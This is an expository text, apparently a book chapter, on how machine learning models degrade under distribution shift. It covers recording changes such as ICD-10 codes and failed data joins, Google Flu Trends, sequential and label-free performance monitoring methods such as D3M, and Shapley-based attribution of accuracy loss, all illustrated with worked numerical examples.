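A conversion table between old and new codes does not always solve the problem. In October 2015 the United States moved from the ICD-9 system of diagnosis codes to ICD-10, which has about five times as many codes. In *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023) used the official mapping to convert the old codes in a large set of insurance claims, but some diagnoses, including chronic ischaemic heart disease, still became about twice as frequent in the records after the switch. Heart disease itself cannot plausibly have become twice as common so suddenly. The AUROC of a model trained on patients up to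 2013 had been declining slowly, then fell rapidly between October and December 2015.

Other models lost little accuracy. *Development of Phenotyping Algorithms for the Identification of Organ Transplant Recipients* reports an F-score (a measure of accuracy explained below) of 0.92 before the switch and 0.89 after it. However, the paper dates the switch to October 2014, a year too early, so its later period includes a year of old codes and the true drop may be larger.

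### Falling activity or a failed join

The hospital knew when it had changed its system, but an engineer who sees only a shift in a model's inputs may not know whether people's behaviour or the recording has changed. Leest and colleagues examine this problem in their 2026 paper on counterfactual model testing, using the music streaming service mentioned earlier, whose model predicts which subscribers will fail to renew. Recorded activity can fall because people listen less or because a matching fault (a failed join) gives active users zeros.

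Suppose the service has 2,000 users. Of the 200 who listened to nothing last month, half will leave, compared with 5% of the other 1,800. The model flags everyone with zero activity. Later, the data shows zero activity for 1,100 users. Either 900 more users have really stopped listening and now leave as often as other inactive users, or the join has failed for half of the users.

The paper measures performance by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged users who do leave) and recall (the share of leavers whom the model flags):

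F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of users the model correctly flags, FP is the number it wrongly flags, and FN is the number of leavers it misses. The score runs from 0 to 1. It excludes loyal users the model correctly leaves alone, who would otherwise dominate the result when few people leave.

| | Users with zero recorded activity | Users who leave | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 200 | 190 | 0.51 |
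| People listen less | 1,100 | 595 | 0.65 |
| Join fails | 1,100 | 190 | 0.22 |

Importance weighting, which gives more weight to the old inactive users, produces an estimate of 0.65 either way. Optimal transport moves the reference cases until their inputs match the new ones, changing those inputs as little as possible overall, and keeps every case's old label. Here it would move 900 active users to zero activity, although only 45 of them will leave, and produce an estimate of 0.22 either way. The first estimate is right if people's habits changed, and the second if the join failed.

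Leest and colleagues ran this comparison on public data from a streaming service. They simulated a change in behaviour by sampling more users with low activity, and a failed join by setting activity to zero in a random half of the rows. The table gives the mean absolute error (the average gap between estimated and actual F1) over 30 random draws.

| Change | Assume F1 is unchanged | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
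|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did better than assuming no change only when the shift was of the kind the method assumes. When both changes happened together, assuming no change worked better than either method, probably because the two changes pushed F1 in opposite directions, as in the invented example.

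### Recreating both changes on labelled data

Leest and colleagues' solution is to use the pipeline's own records. In the invented example, the engineer could see from a log of joins that half had failed. Among users whose joins succeeded, 10% would have zero activity, as before, so the engineer could conclude that listening habits had not changed. If people had instead stopped listening, the log would contain no extra failures and 55% of users would have zero activity.

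The engineer then recreates these changes in the reference data, for which she has labels. To imitate the fault, she makes the join fail for the same share of reference users and fills in zeros, as the live system does. To imitate a change in the population, she weights the reference users to match current users on variables that the fault did not affect, such as age and country. If the joins failed at random, she can also match on activity, using values from current users whose joins succeeded. Running the model on the altered and weighted data gives an estimate of its current F1. Running it again with one fault undone shows how much repairing that fault would improve F1.

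Other faults have to be imitated differently. If a table has not been refreshed for a week, the engineer replaces each reference user's values with those from a week earlier. If the software has started to convert currencies differently, she works out the new conversion by comparing recent raw values with the results they produced.

The tests used twelve benchmark data sets plus data on churn, trip durations and loan defaults, and the researchers introduced the faults themselves. When values were missing from the churn data, the method's mean error in estimated F1 was 0.068, compared with 0.112 for assuming no change, 0.099 for importance weighting and 0.157 for optimal transport. The error rose to 0.095 when the method recreated only the population change and to 0.102 when it recreated only the fault, so both parts helped. When values were missing from the loan data, the method was slightly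 less accurate than assuming no change, with an error of 0.034 against 0.029.

A simulated twelve-week deployment showed why it is useful to estimate the value of a repair. In week 6, a join that supplies user profiles failed for many users, but fixing it would have helped little, while an incorrect mapping of payment methods did much more damage. In week 12, refreshing out-of-date activity data would have lowered F1 because the loss in recall would have outweighed the gain in precision.

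In week 8 of the same deployment, the share of users leaving almost doubled and the model's performance fell sharply, but the estimate did not show the fall. The fall also occurred in the data without the simulated faults, and its cause is unknown. Weighting by age, country and similar variables assumes that people who match on those variables still behave and leave as before. Neither the join log nor the weights will show a change in that relationship.

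The main tests also gave the method a correct list of the faults. The errors grew when four faults occurred together and the researchers left some off the list. They did not test what happens when an engineer identifies the wrong fault, and they have not yet tried the method on a live system.

### Tracing a shift through a system map

Recreating a fault requires a reasonably good idea of where it lies. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining the software's lineage and the causal graph of the outside world in one map. The map has separate nodes for real quantities, such as how much people use a service, and for the stored data that stand in for them. Other nodes represent conditions that affect the processing, such as a model's version or a table's age.

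In their example, a company predicts which customers may leave, decides whom to contact, and uses another model to rank the promotions it could offer. When the rankings shift one day, the team that runs the ranking model starts with an overview of only the final output of each part of the system. A statistical attribution method, like those discussed in "Finding which change caused the loss of accuracy", indicates that the activity features have changed and that the later steps still work as before.

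The data engineers then open a detailed view of the pipeline that produces those features. If errors in reading the raw logs have increased, they have found the cause. If reading errors and data freshness are normal, and the daily activity counts had already changed when they entered the pipeline, the team moves to the view of the outside world, where the quality of the service affects how much people use it. A recent outage would explain the drop, and the team would need to retrain the model only if the effect lasted.

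If none of the known outside causes has changed either, the procedure ends without an answer. A cause that the map's makers didn't think to include may have changed, or the pipeline may have a fault that nobody measures. The map is still a proposal, and the paper leaves its evaluation to later work.

### Google Flu Trends

What happens in the world is not always clearly separate from how it is recorded. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used search queries to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. *Social media*, an article on outbreak surveillance, describes how Google compared 50 million common queries with official figures and combined the 45 that matched best in a linear model. The estimates were initially reported as 97% accurate. Choosing queries this way did not require anyone to know why people made them.

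The model first failed seriously during the 2009 swine flu. According to *Psychological AI*, the model had learned that flu is high in winter and low in summer, and it underestimated doctor visits for months when the new virus broke that pattern. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) reports that Google introduced a new version in September 2009, built with data from the start of the pandemic. The number of queries grew to about 160. Between August 2011 and September 2013, the estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, sometimes by more than 50%. After two more updates, Google closed the service in 2015.

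*Social media* mentions two explanations for the overestimates. News about flu prompted people to search for it, and the model could not distinguish flu searches from searches about illnesses with similar symptoms. Changes to the search service may also have contributed, though how much is uncertain. If a search engine begins to suggest flu-related terms, flu queries can rise even when no more people are ill.

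The redesign of the search page can count as a change in the world or as a recording change, depending on what the query counts are meant to measure. If they are meant to measure what people search for, they were still correct, and the world changed because people with the same symptoms became more likely to search for flu. If they are meant to measure illness, the search page was part of the instrument, so redesigning it was a recording change.

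The second view fits the purpose of Google Flu Trends better, but the hospital's remedy would not have worked here. Experts could match the two codes for heart rate because both referred to the same quantity. No table can convert the searches people make on a new page into those they would have made on the old one. Google could have estimated the difference by showing each version to a random group of users, but nobody outside the company could run that experiment.

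Researchers could also correct much of the error without knowing its cause. In *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* (2014), Martin, Xu and Yasui adjusted the estimates using the past relationship between changes in the estimates and changes in the official figures. Of the 29 weeks from 2010 to 2013 when flu was above its seasonal baseline, the original estimates were within 10% of the official figure in two, and the adjusted estimates in 17. This kind of correction needs true outcomes to compare with the estimates, which the official flu figures regularly supplied.

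## Detecting a harmful change early

Official flu figures gave researchers a regular check on Google's estimates, but a lender has to wait months for its labels. Meanwhile, its engineers can test whether the model's inputs have changed, but they can't tell from that alone whether its predictions have become worse.

### Changed data and worse predictions

A common check is a two-sample test, which compares new inputs with reference inputs and raises an alarm if chance is unlikely to explain the difference. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers use input changes as a stand-in for performance when labels are missing.

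In large samples, these tests detect changes too small to matter. Suppose the share of freezing mornings in the energy supplier's data rises from 30% to 31%. Over 100,000 readings, that rise is about seven times the typical chance variation, so a test would almost certainly raise an alarm. Yet the supplier's expected loss would fall slightly, from 0.170 to 0.169. Testing many inputs also produces false alarms. A team that tests 200 inputs every day at the 5% level will get about ten a day even if nothing has changed.

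The apparent size of a change is also a poor guide to the harm it does. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small neural network on clean images of handwritten digits, then tested it on images they had blurred, scribbled on or moved sideways. They counted a change as harmful if the error rate rose by more than ten percentage points. Moving the digits was the only change that was consistently harmful, although it looks the mildest to a human.

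Tests on inputs can also miss a serious failure. When households began heating their homes on more of the mild mornings, the supplier's expected loss rose from 0.17 to 0.31 while the temperatures stayed the same. A 5% test on temperature would raise an alarm 5% of the time, the same rate as before the change.

### How long the labels take

Suppose a lender approves 50 loans a day and learns after 90 days whether each borrower has defaulted. Every approval is a prediction that the borrower will repay, so every default is an error. The error rate is 10% until one day it rises to 13%.

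To detect a rise from p₀ to p₁, the lender needs roughly this many labelled loans:

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Here n is about 670. At the old rate, 670 loans would produce 67 defaults, give or take about 8, and there would be 80 or more only about 5% of the time. At the new rate, the lender can expect 87 defaults and would see 80 or more about 80% of the time.

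The lender approves 670 loans in 13 days and then waits 90 days for the last of their labels to arrive, so the alarm comes after roughly 103 days. By then the lender has approved more than 5,000 loans at the higher error rate, which will lead to about 155 extra defaults.

| Error rate rises from 10% to | Labelled loans needed | Days to approve them | Alarm after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 5,730 | 115 | 205 days |
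| 13% | 670 | 13 | 103 days |
| 20% | 69 | 1 | 91 days |

When a failure is severe, almost all of the detection delay comes from waiting for labels, which no statistical refinement can shorten, but when it is mild, the number of loans matters more. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they assume the lender knows the old error rate exactly and starts counting on the day of the change.

### Testing after every label

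Engineers rarely know that day in advance, so they test repeatedly. If they run a separate 5% test on each week's loans, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Retesting all the accumulated data after each new label also raises the false alarm rate above its intended level, as Podkopaev and Ramdas show in a simulation. Dividing the 5% among all future tests would limit false alarms, but it would make each test so strict that it would detect real changes late.

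A sequential test avoids this problem. Engineers can check it after every label, and the chance that it will ever raise a false alarm stays below a chosen limit. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who bets that each loan will default. She starts with one unit of money. A default multiplies her money by 1.3, and a repaid loan multiplies it by 0.967. If 10% of loans default, these bets are fair:

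0.10 × 1.3 + 0.90 × 0.967 = 1

In a series of fair bets, the chance that her money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however long she plays. The lender can therefore raise an alarm at 20 units and have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one. If the default rate rises to 13% as she starts, she reaches 20 units after about 670 loans on average. If it rises to 20%, she needs about 120.

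Podkopaev and Ramdas use bounds of this kind in a test that also allows for uncertainty about the old error rate and for a tolerance:

1. From the reference data, calculate an upper bound on the old expected loss that has at most a 2.5% chance of being too low.
2. After each new label, calculate a lower bound on the new expected loss. The chance that this bound is ever too high must also be at most 2.5%.
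3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

If both bounds are correct, an alarm occurs only when the loss has risen by more than the tolerance. A false alarm therefore requires at least one incorrect bound, so its probability is at most 5%. This holds for any kind of distribution shift, provided the loss has a fixed maximum. Labels may arrive late, but this delays the alarm.

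This protection makes the test slower to raise an alarm. In one simulation with 1,000 reference cases, the upper bound on the old error rate was about 2.5 points above the measured rate. With a tolerance of five points, the alarm went off only once the lower bound on the new error rate was about 7.5 points above the old measured rate.

A long period of good performance can also delay the alarm. After 5,000 loans at the old default rate, the gambler would typically have less than a billionth of a unit left and would take a very long time to recover. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe an established remedy, which is to start a new test every day and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. This will eventually produce a false alarm, but the lender can control the average time until it happens. For that average to be at least 1,000 days, each gambler has to reach 1,000 units instead of 20. If the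 default rate rises to 13%, reaching 1,000 units takes up to about 1,500 loans on average, or 30 days of approvals, and the alarm comes after about 120 days.

Later work develops this approach. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected detection delay is shorter when the loss rises more. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) tracks the current loss instead of the average since monitoring began. For credit models, *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) proposes a continuous test of whether the model still identifies the riskier loans, which changes in the overall level of risk do not affect. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), no one had yet applied such methods to deciding whether an organisation has enough evidence to govern its risk models.

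### Stretching a few labels further

If true labels are expensive, a second model can label the remaining cases, and a few true labels can correct for its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues build a sequential test on this idea. Suppose the lender's model disagrees with the second model's labels on 9% of 1,500 new cases. On another 100 cases with true labels, it disagrees with the second model's labels on 10% and with the true labels on 14%. The second model's labels therefore understate the error rate by about four points, so the corrected estimate is 13%. The test's limit on false alarms holds even if the second model is poor, but the alarm then comes later.

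They tested the method with one true label and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. In an image task with gradually increasing noise, the average loss crossed the permitted level at step 600. The method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for a test that used only the true labels. A monitor that used no true labels raised no alarm during the experiment.

In another test, the monitored system was a small language model that answered questions. The questions became harder from step 200, and the model's average loss crossed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with the second model's labels and 530 without them. Stronger labelling models led to earlier alarms.

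These gains are useful but modest, and they come from needing fewer true labels. The lender would still wait 90 days for the first label. The method suits cases where an expert can label a few examples immediately, such as when a doctor reads a sample of scans.

### Estimating errors from confidence

To avoid the wait altogether, engineers need a signal they can calculate from new inputs alone. Many models report a confidence with each prediction, and average thresholded confidence, the method Garg and colleagues introduced in 2022, converts it into an estimated error rate:

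1. Run the model on labelled reference data and record its confidence in each prediction.
2. Find the threshold at which the share of cases with lower confidence equals the model's error rate. If the model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases, the threshold lies just above the 100th-lowest confidence, say 62%.
3. Run the model on new, unlabelled cases. The share with confidence below 62% is the estimated error rate.

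If 130 of 1,000 new cases fall below the threshold, the estimated error rate is 13%. Those 130 need not be the cases the model gets wrong, since only the totals have to match. On image and text benchmarks, Garg and colleagues found the method two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. The method would give the lender an estimate on the day of the change.

The method cannot detect any concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, because the model's confidence depends only on its inputs. It can also go wrong when the inputs change. Suppose the energy supplier's model has 90% confidence on mornings recorded as freezing and 80% on mild ones. To match its reference error rate of 17%, the method has to count 17 of every 70 mild mornings as errors, chosen at random because their confidence is equal. When the recorded share of mild mornings falls from 70% to 35%, the estimated error rate falls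 to 8.5%. The true rate would also fall, to 13.5%, if the cause were more houses at high altitude, but it would rise to 38% if the cause were software replacing missing readings with 0 °C.

### Monitoring how the model uses its inputs

In *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) monitors a different signal, the distribution of feature attributions. A feature attribution measures how much one input contributed to a prediction. In a linear model, it can be the input's coefficient multiplied by the difference between the input's value and its average. If a loan score falls by 2 points for each late payment, an applicant with three more late payments than average has an attribution of −6 for that input.

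The engineer calculates attributions for reference cases and new cases, then trains a classifier to tell the two sets of attributions apart. If the classifier does better than chance, the model is using its inputs differently, which Mougan Navarro calls an explanation shift. A change in an input that the model ignores does not raise an alarm, because that input's attribution is zero before and after the change. The engineer can also see which inputs account for the difference.

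An explanation shift may still be harmless. If many new applicants have no late payments, the attributions will change even if the model predicts their repayments perfectly. The method also misses a pure concept shift, since the same model gives the same attributions for the same inputs.

### Disagreement among plausible models

Many models can fit the same training data almost equally well. They tend to agree on familiar cases and may disagree on unfamiliar ones, where the training data constrain their predictions less. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses this disagreement in an algorithm called D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring).

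1. **Train.** Train a neural network whose last layer produces a probability distribution over the scores for each class, instead of a single set of scores. The deployed model uses the average prediction. Random draws from the distribution stand in for other plausible versions of the model.
2. **Calibrate.** Take a batch of reference cases that were not used in training. For each of 5,000 random draws, calculate the share of cases on which it disagrees with the deployed model, and record the highest share. Repeat this for 1,000 batches to find out how much disagreement is normal.
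3. **Deploy.** Calculate the highest disagreement in the same way for a batch of new, unlabelled cases. Raise an alarm if it is above the 90th percentile of the reference values.

For example, if the highest disagreement is below 24% in 90% of the reference batches, a new batch with 32% disagreement triggers an alarm. Setting the threshold at the 90th percentile gives an intended false alarm rate of 10% per batch. The engineer doesn't need labels or the original training data after deployment, which helps when privacy rules restrict access to patients' records.

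Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts already known to harm models. In the first, a heart disease model was trained on patients from Cleveland and Hungary, then applied to patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. The second was a shift from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, to a newer set collected in a similar way. In the third, Camelyon17, a cancer detection model was applied to tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data. The table shows how often D3M raised an alarm.

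| New cases per batch | Heart disease | Photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

At 50 applications a day, a batch of 200 would take four days to collect, compared with the lender's 103 days. The results were unstable with small batches, and on the heart disease data, Detectron, an older method based on disagreement, did better than D3M with 20 or 50 patients. Unlike D3M, Detectron requires keeping the training data and adjusting models after deployment.

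The detection rates are probably higher than a team would get in practice. The researchers chose settings partly by how well they detected these shifts, but a team cannot tune a monitor on a failure that has not happened yet. They also reported only runs in which the false alarm rate on unseen reference data was below 10%. Even that rate may be too high for frequent checks, because a team testing one batch a day could get a false alarm every ten days on average.

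Another test of D3M used a model that predicted whether hospital patients would die within 14 days, with records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. When the model was trained on adults aged 18 to 52 and patients over 85 were added to the new data, its performance fell, and D3M and the other methods raised alarms. When it was trained on records from before 2018 and tested on each half-year up to 2021, its performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the alternatives, several of which test for any change in the data.

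### What the D3M guarantee covers

The proofs cover an idealised version of D3M that searches every candidate model with a low error rate on the training data. They assume two possible outcomes and no concept shift. If none of these models disagrees with the deployed model more on the new data than on the old, then with enough training data the false alarm rate is at most slightly above the chosen level.

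The link between disagreement and actual errors is weaker. If the deployed model gets worse, at least one plausible model must disagree with it more than before, because the correct rule is assumed to be one of the plausible models. But disagreement can also rise on cases that the deployed model gets right. The paper gives a condition under which more disagreement would prove that the model had become worse, but no real shift can meet it. Disagreement would have to rise by at least twice the distance between the old and new input distributions (the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of inputs), and a step in the same proof implies that it cannot rise by more than the distance itself. The evidence that D3M ignores harmless shifts is therefore mainly experimental.

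Nguyen and colleagues also prove that D3M can miss a harmful shift no matter how many new cases it receives. Suppose there are two plausible alternatives to the deployed model. The first disagrees with it on 2% of old cases and 8% of new ones, and the second on 10% of old cases and 5% of new ones. The highest disagreement falls from 10% to 8%, so D3M raises no alarm. But if the first alternative is the correct rule, the deployed model's error rate has risen from 2% to 8%. A better-trained model makes such a miss less likely, because there are fewer plausible alternatives that disagree strongly with it on old cases.

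D3M also misses a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, and it can miss a recording fault that produces familiar values. For example, 0 °C is a familiar temperature, so the versions of the energy supplier's model would not disagree in their predictions even if a fault recorded many false zeros. No label-free method can work for every shift, so the choice of method depends on which shifts the engineer expects.

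### What knowledge of the process adds

Engineers who know how the data are generated can detect a harmful change sooner, because they know what to check before the labels arrive. Suppose the lender's software looks up each applicant's income in another database, and normally 1% of lookups fail. If half of all lookups start to fail, there is a 95% chance of at least three failures among the next ten applicants. At the normal rate, that would happen in about one in 9,000 batches of ten. The engineer can discover the fault on the first day, but only if she knows about the lookup and records its failures. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) lists other properties to check before data reach the model, such as whether the data are complete, up to date and in the expected format.

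She can also choose which changes to ignore. If the lender has just opened branches in a richer region, she expects incomes to rise. She can reweight old loans to match the new mix of applicants and ignore the change if the predicted error rate stays within the tolerance. Watching only a few important variables also reduces false alarms. Five daily tests at the 0.1% level produce about one false alarm every 200 days, while 200 daily tests at the 5% level produce about ten a day. But she may miss a change in a variable she doesn't watch.

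An early outcome can sometimes stand in for a late one. Suppose half of the borrowers who will default and 2% of those who will repay miss their first payment, and the lender learns of missed payments after 30 days. When the default rate rises from 10% to 13%, the share of missed first payments rises from 6.8% to 8.2%. Detecting this smaller difference takes about 2,010 loans, three times as many as before. But the lender approves that many in 40 days and waits only 30 more, so the alarm comes after 70 days instead of 103.

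The stand-in works only while the mechanism that connects it to the final outcome stays the same. If the lender lets new customers skip their first payment, missed payments will fall even if defaults rise. If the direct debit system failed, missed payments would rise even if defaults did not, causing a false alarm. The final outcomes can also mislead when people act on the model's predictions, as discussed in "When using the model changes the process".

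Knowing the date of a possible change also speeds up detection. If the lender changes its application form on 1 June, the engineer can start a single test that day and needs about 670 loans to detect the rise to 13%. Without a date, the daily restarts described above could require about 1,500 loans, which would take up to 17 days longer.

These savings come from invented numbers, and none of the work on early detection described above measures the real gain. Podkopaev and Ramdas, Zhang and colleagues, and Nguyen and colleagues compare statistical methods with one another but do not test whether a team that knows the process detects failures sooner. Leest and colleagues came closer in their experiments with recreated faults, but they measured the accuracy of performance estimates, not the time to an alarm. Evidence from live systems is generally scarce. Of the 78 sources in the 2026 review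 by Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation and only nine report one in live production.

### Gradual and abrupt failures

The amount of warning engineers can get also depends on how suddenly a model fails. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) tested four standard types of model at increasing intervals after training them on historical data from healthcare operations, transport, finance and weather. Quality declined over time in 91% of cases. Some models got worse gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly.

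Both patterns appeared in the medical records discussed earlier. The failure was abrupt when the hospital replaced its system, while performance on the insurance claims declined slowly before the diagnosis codes changed. But performance does not always decline. The mortality model in Nguyen and colleagues' study performed almost as well throughout four years that included the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

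An abrupt failure often has a cause with a known date, such as a software release, so an engineer who records such events knows when to start a test. A gradual failure may have no such date, and late labels understate how severe it has become. If the lender's error rate starts at 10% and rises by one percentage point a month, the labels that arrive in month six describe loans approved in month three. They show an error rate of 13%, when the rate for loans approved in month six is already 16%.

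## Finding which change caused the loss of accuracy

When the lender's labels arrive, late, and show a higher error rate, its engineers still have to find out why the rate rose. Applicants may have become poorer, people with the same income may have become more likely to default, or both. Attribution divides the change in performance among the mechanisms that changed, so the engineers know where to look first.

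### One rise in loss, two possible causes

In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang and colleagues use a simple example to show that performance figures alone cannot identify the cause. Suppose a model predicts Y as half of X, and its loss is the squared error, meaning the square of the gap between prediction and truth. Two different processes could produce its data:

- X causes Y, as the size of a house affects its price. X has a variance of 1, and Y equals X plus random noise.
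- Y causes X, as the severity of an infection affects a blood marker. Y has a variance of 1, and X equals Y plus random noise.

In each process, the mean of the cause moves from 0 to 2 and nothing else changes. The expected loss rises by 1 in both. For a model that predicts φX, the rise is

(1 − φ)² × (μ₂² − μ₁²)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the old and new means, so here it is 0.25 × 4 = 1. The whole rise comes from P(X) in the first process and from P(Y) in the second.

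An engineer with data on both variables can check which conditional distribution stayed the same, as well as measuring the loss. P(Y | X) stays the same in the first process and P(X | Y) in the second, so she can tell the two apart if she is sure that only one mechanism changed. If several may have changed at once, either graph can describe the new data, which is why Zhang and colleagues assume a known graph.

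### Mechanisms as players

The method uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players, and treats the mechanisms as the players.

1. **List the mechanisms.** The graph supplies one conditional distribution for each variable.
2. **Form coalitions.** A coalition is any set of mechanisms. For each one, imagine a hybrid world in which the mechanisms in the coalition have their new form and all the others keep their old form.
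3. **Value each coalition.** Its value, v(C), is the model's expected loss in that hybrid world minus its old expected loss.
4. **Average over orders.** Switch the mechanisms to their new form one at a time and note how much the loss rises at each switch. A mechanism's share is its average rise over every possible order.

As a formula, the share of mechanism d is

share(d) = Σ [|C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {d}) − v(C)]

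where n is the number of mechanisms, |C| is the size of a coalition, and the sum runs over all coalitions that do not contain d. With six mechanisms there are 64 coalitions. With 20 there are more than a million, so engineers then have to approximate.

Most of the hybrid worlds never existed, so the method simulates their data by reweighting old cases. A case's weight is the product of one ratio for each mechanism in the coalition. Each ratio is the probability, under the new mechanism, of the value of the variable that the mechanism determines, given its causes, divided by the same probability under the old mechanism.

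Two classifiers trained to distinguish new cases from old ones can estimate this ratio. Suppose the mechanism is income given age, and the old and new samples are equally large. A classifier that uses only an applicant's age gives a 60% chance that she is a new case, or odds of 1.5. A classifier that uses both her age and income gives 75%, or odds of 3. The ratio is 3 / 1.5 = 2, so her income is twice as common at her age as it used to be.

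### A worked example

Suppose a model predicts that Y equals X. At first, Y is X plus noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and X also has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then the mean of X rises to 2 and the true slope falls from 1 to 0.5, so Y is now half of X plus the same noise.

The noise always contributes 1 to the expected loss. A wrong slope adds the squared error in the slope times the average of X², which is the variance of X plus its squared mean. With the new slope, this error adds 0.25 × (1 + 0) = 0.25 at the old mean of X and 0.25 × (1 + 4) = 1.25 at the new mean.

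| Mechanisms in their new form | Expected loss | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0 |
| Inputs only | 1.00 | 0 |
| Outcome mechanism only | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Both | 2.25 | 1.25 |

If the inputs change first, they add nothing to the error and the slope then adds 1.25. If the slope changes first, it adds 0.25 and the inputs then add 1.00. The averages are 0.50 for the inputs and 0.75 for the slope. The change in inputs would have done no harm by itself, but it moved the cases to where the wrong slope matters more, so the inputs receive 40% of the rise.

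Shares can also be negative. A model that predicts half of X would have been wrong before the changes and right after them, and its expected loss would have fallen from 1.25 to 1.00. The inputs would again have a share of 0.50, but the outcome mechanism would have a share of −0.75.

### Intensive care patients

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on a database of about 200,000 intensive care records from 208 American hospitals. They trained a model to predict deaths in four Midwestern hospitals and tested it in four Southern ones, where they limited themselves to 250 patients. They measured the model's loss by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of death and the outcome, which is 1 if the patient dies and 0 if she survives. If the model gives a patient a 20% risk of death, the squared difference is 0.64 if she dies and 0.04 if she survives.

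Earlier research had found that such models lose little accuracy when moved between regions. The researchers therefore created a larger shift by making patients under 63 five times as likely as older ones to enter the Midwestern sample. The Brier score rose by 0.0366 between the regions, and the method attributed 0.0108 (29.5%) of that increase to the difference in age.

They then added more older patients to the Midwestern data and trained a new model. They report that it performed 10.8% better in the South and that the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. (These percentages have the same digits as 0.0108 and 0.0366, which may be a coincidence or a slip in the paper.) The new model also did better than one trained on data from both regions and one trained only on the few Southern patients. Once age no longer mattered much, other mechanisms, such as how vital signs depend on age and demographics,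 accounted for larger shares of the gap.

The study shows that the method can find a change the researchers planted and that the finding can suggest a useful repair. It provides less evidence about the other 70% of the rise, because nobody knows its true causes.

### Tumour images

In another test, Zhang and colleagues used Camelyon17 tissue slides from five hospitals. For each hospital, they trained a model on its slides to recognise tumours, tested it on slides from the other four, and divided each loss of accuracy between the change in the distribution of images, P(image), and the change in how labels depend on images, P(label | image). They attributed most of the loss to the change in P(image). This agrees with earlier findings that models for these slides improve when adapted to unlabelled images from the new hospital.

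The researchers drew the arrow from image to label because pathologists assign the labels by looking at the images. The arrow could also run from tumour to image, since a tumour changes how tissue looks. The two mechanisms would then be how often tumours occur and how tissue looks with and without them. If hospitals stain their slides differently, this would be a change in P(image) under the first graph and in P(image | tumour) under the second, but the hospitals would need the same remedy either way.

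### When the graph is wrong

A wrong graph can also alter how much of the loss of accuracy is attributed to each change. In the clinic's outbreak, the model's error rate rose from 11% to 13%. With the correct graph, in which the condition causes the test result, the change in the condition's frequency accounts for the entire increase of two percentage points.

If the engineer draws the arrow from the test result to the condition, her mechanisms become the mix of test results and the chance of having the condition given each result. The outbreak changed both. Changing only the mix would raise the error rate to about 18%, and changing only the chances would leave it at about 11%. The method would assign +4.5 points to the mix and −2.5 to the chances. These add up to the correct total, but from them she could conclude that there were two large, opposing changes when there was only one.

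Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation where only the relationship between X and Y changed. Their method attributed none of the accuracy loss to the inputs when the graph was correct, but split the loss between both mechanisms when the arrow was reversed. They think this split may still be meaningful, though less concise.

Replacing the graph's mechanisms with the overall distribution of each variable is a cruder error, and it gave worse results. In a set of coloured handwritten digits, colour matched the label 85% of the time, and a standard model learned to rely on it. When the researchers changed how often colour matched the label, the method with the correct graph assigned the loss of accuracy to the mechanism linking colour to the label. A second model, trained not to depend on colour, lost almost no accuracy from the same change. When the researchers used the overall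 distributions instead of the graph's mechanisms, the method assigned none of the loss to colour, because both colours were still equally common.

### Explaining the shift instead of the loss

The method of Zhang and colleagues builds on *Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021), which divides up the change in the data itself. The paper measures this change by relative entropy, which is large when the new data would have been surprising under the old distribution. For the joint distribution of all variables, relative entropy is a sum with one term for each mechanism, so averaging over the orders in which the mechanisms could be changed is unnecessary.

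Its result can differ greatly from an attribution of the loss. In the worked example, the term for the inputs is 2.0 and the term for the outcome mechanism is 0.625, so the inputs account for 76% of the shift. These figures are the same for every model, including the one that predicts half of X, which performed better after the shift.

Analysts often want to explain a change in one variable, such as average stock levels in a warehouse. The simple sum no longer works in this case, so Budhathoki and colleagues use Shapley values. They applied this method to 1994 American census records to explain why more men than women earned over $50,000. An algorithm found which of three variables (education, occupation and income) were directly connected, and the researchers used their own knowledge to choose the directions. Almost all of the difference arose because men and women with the same level of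 education had different jobs.

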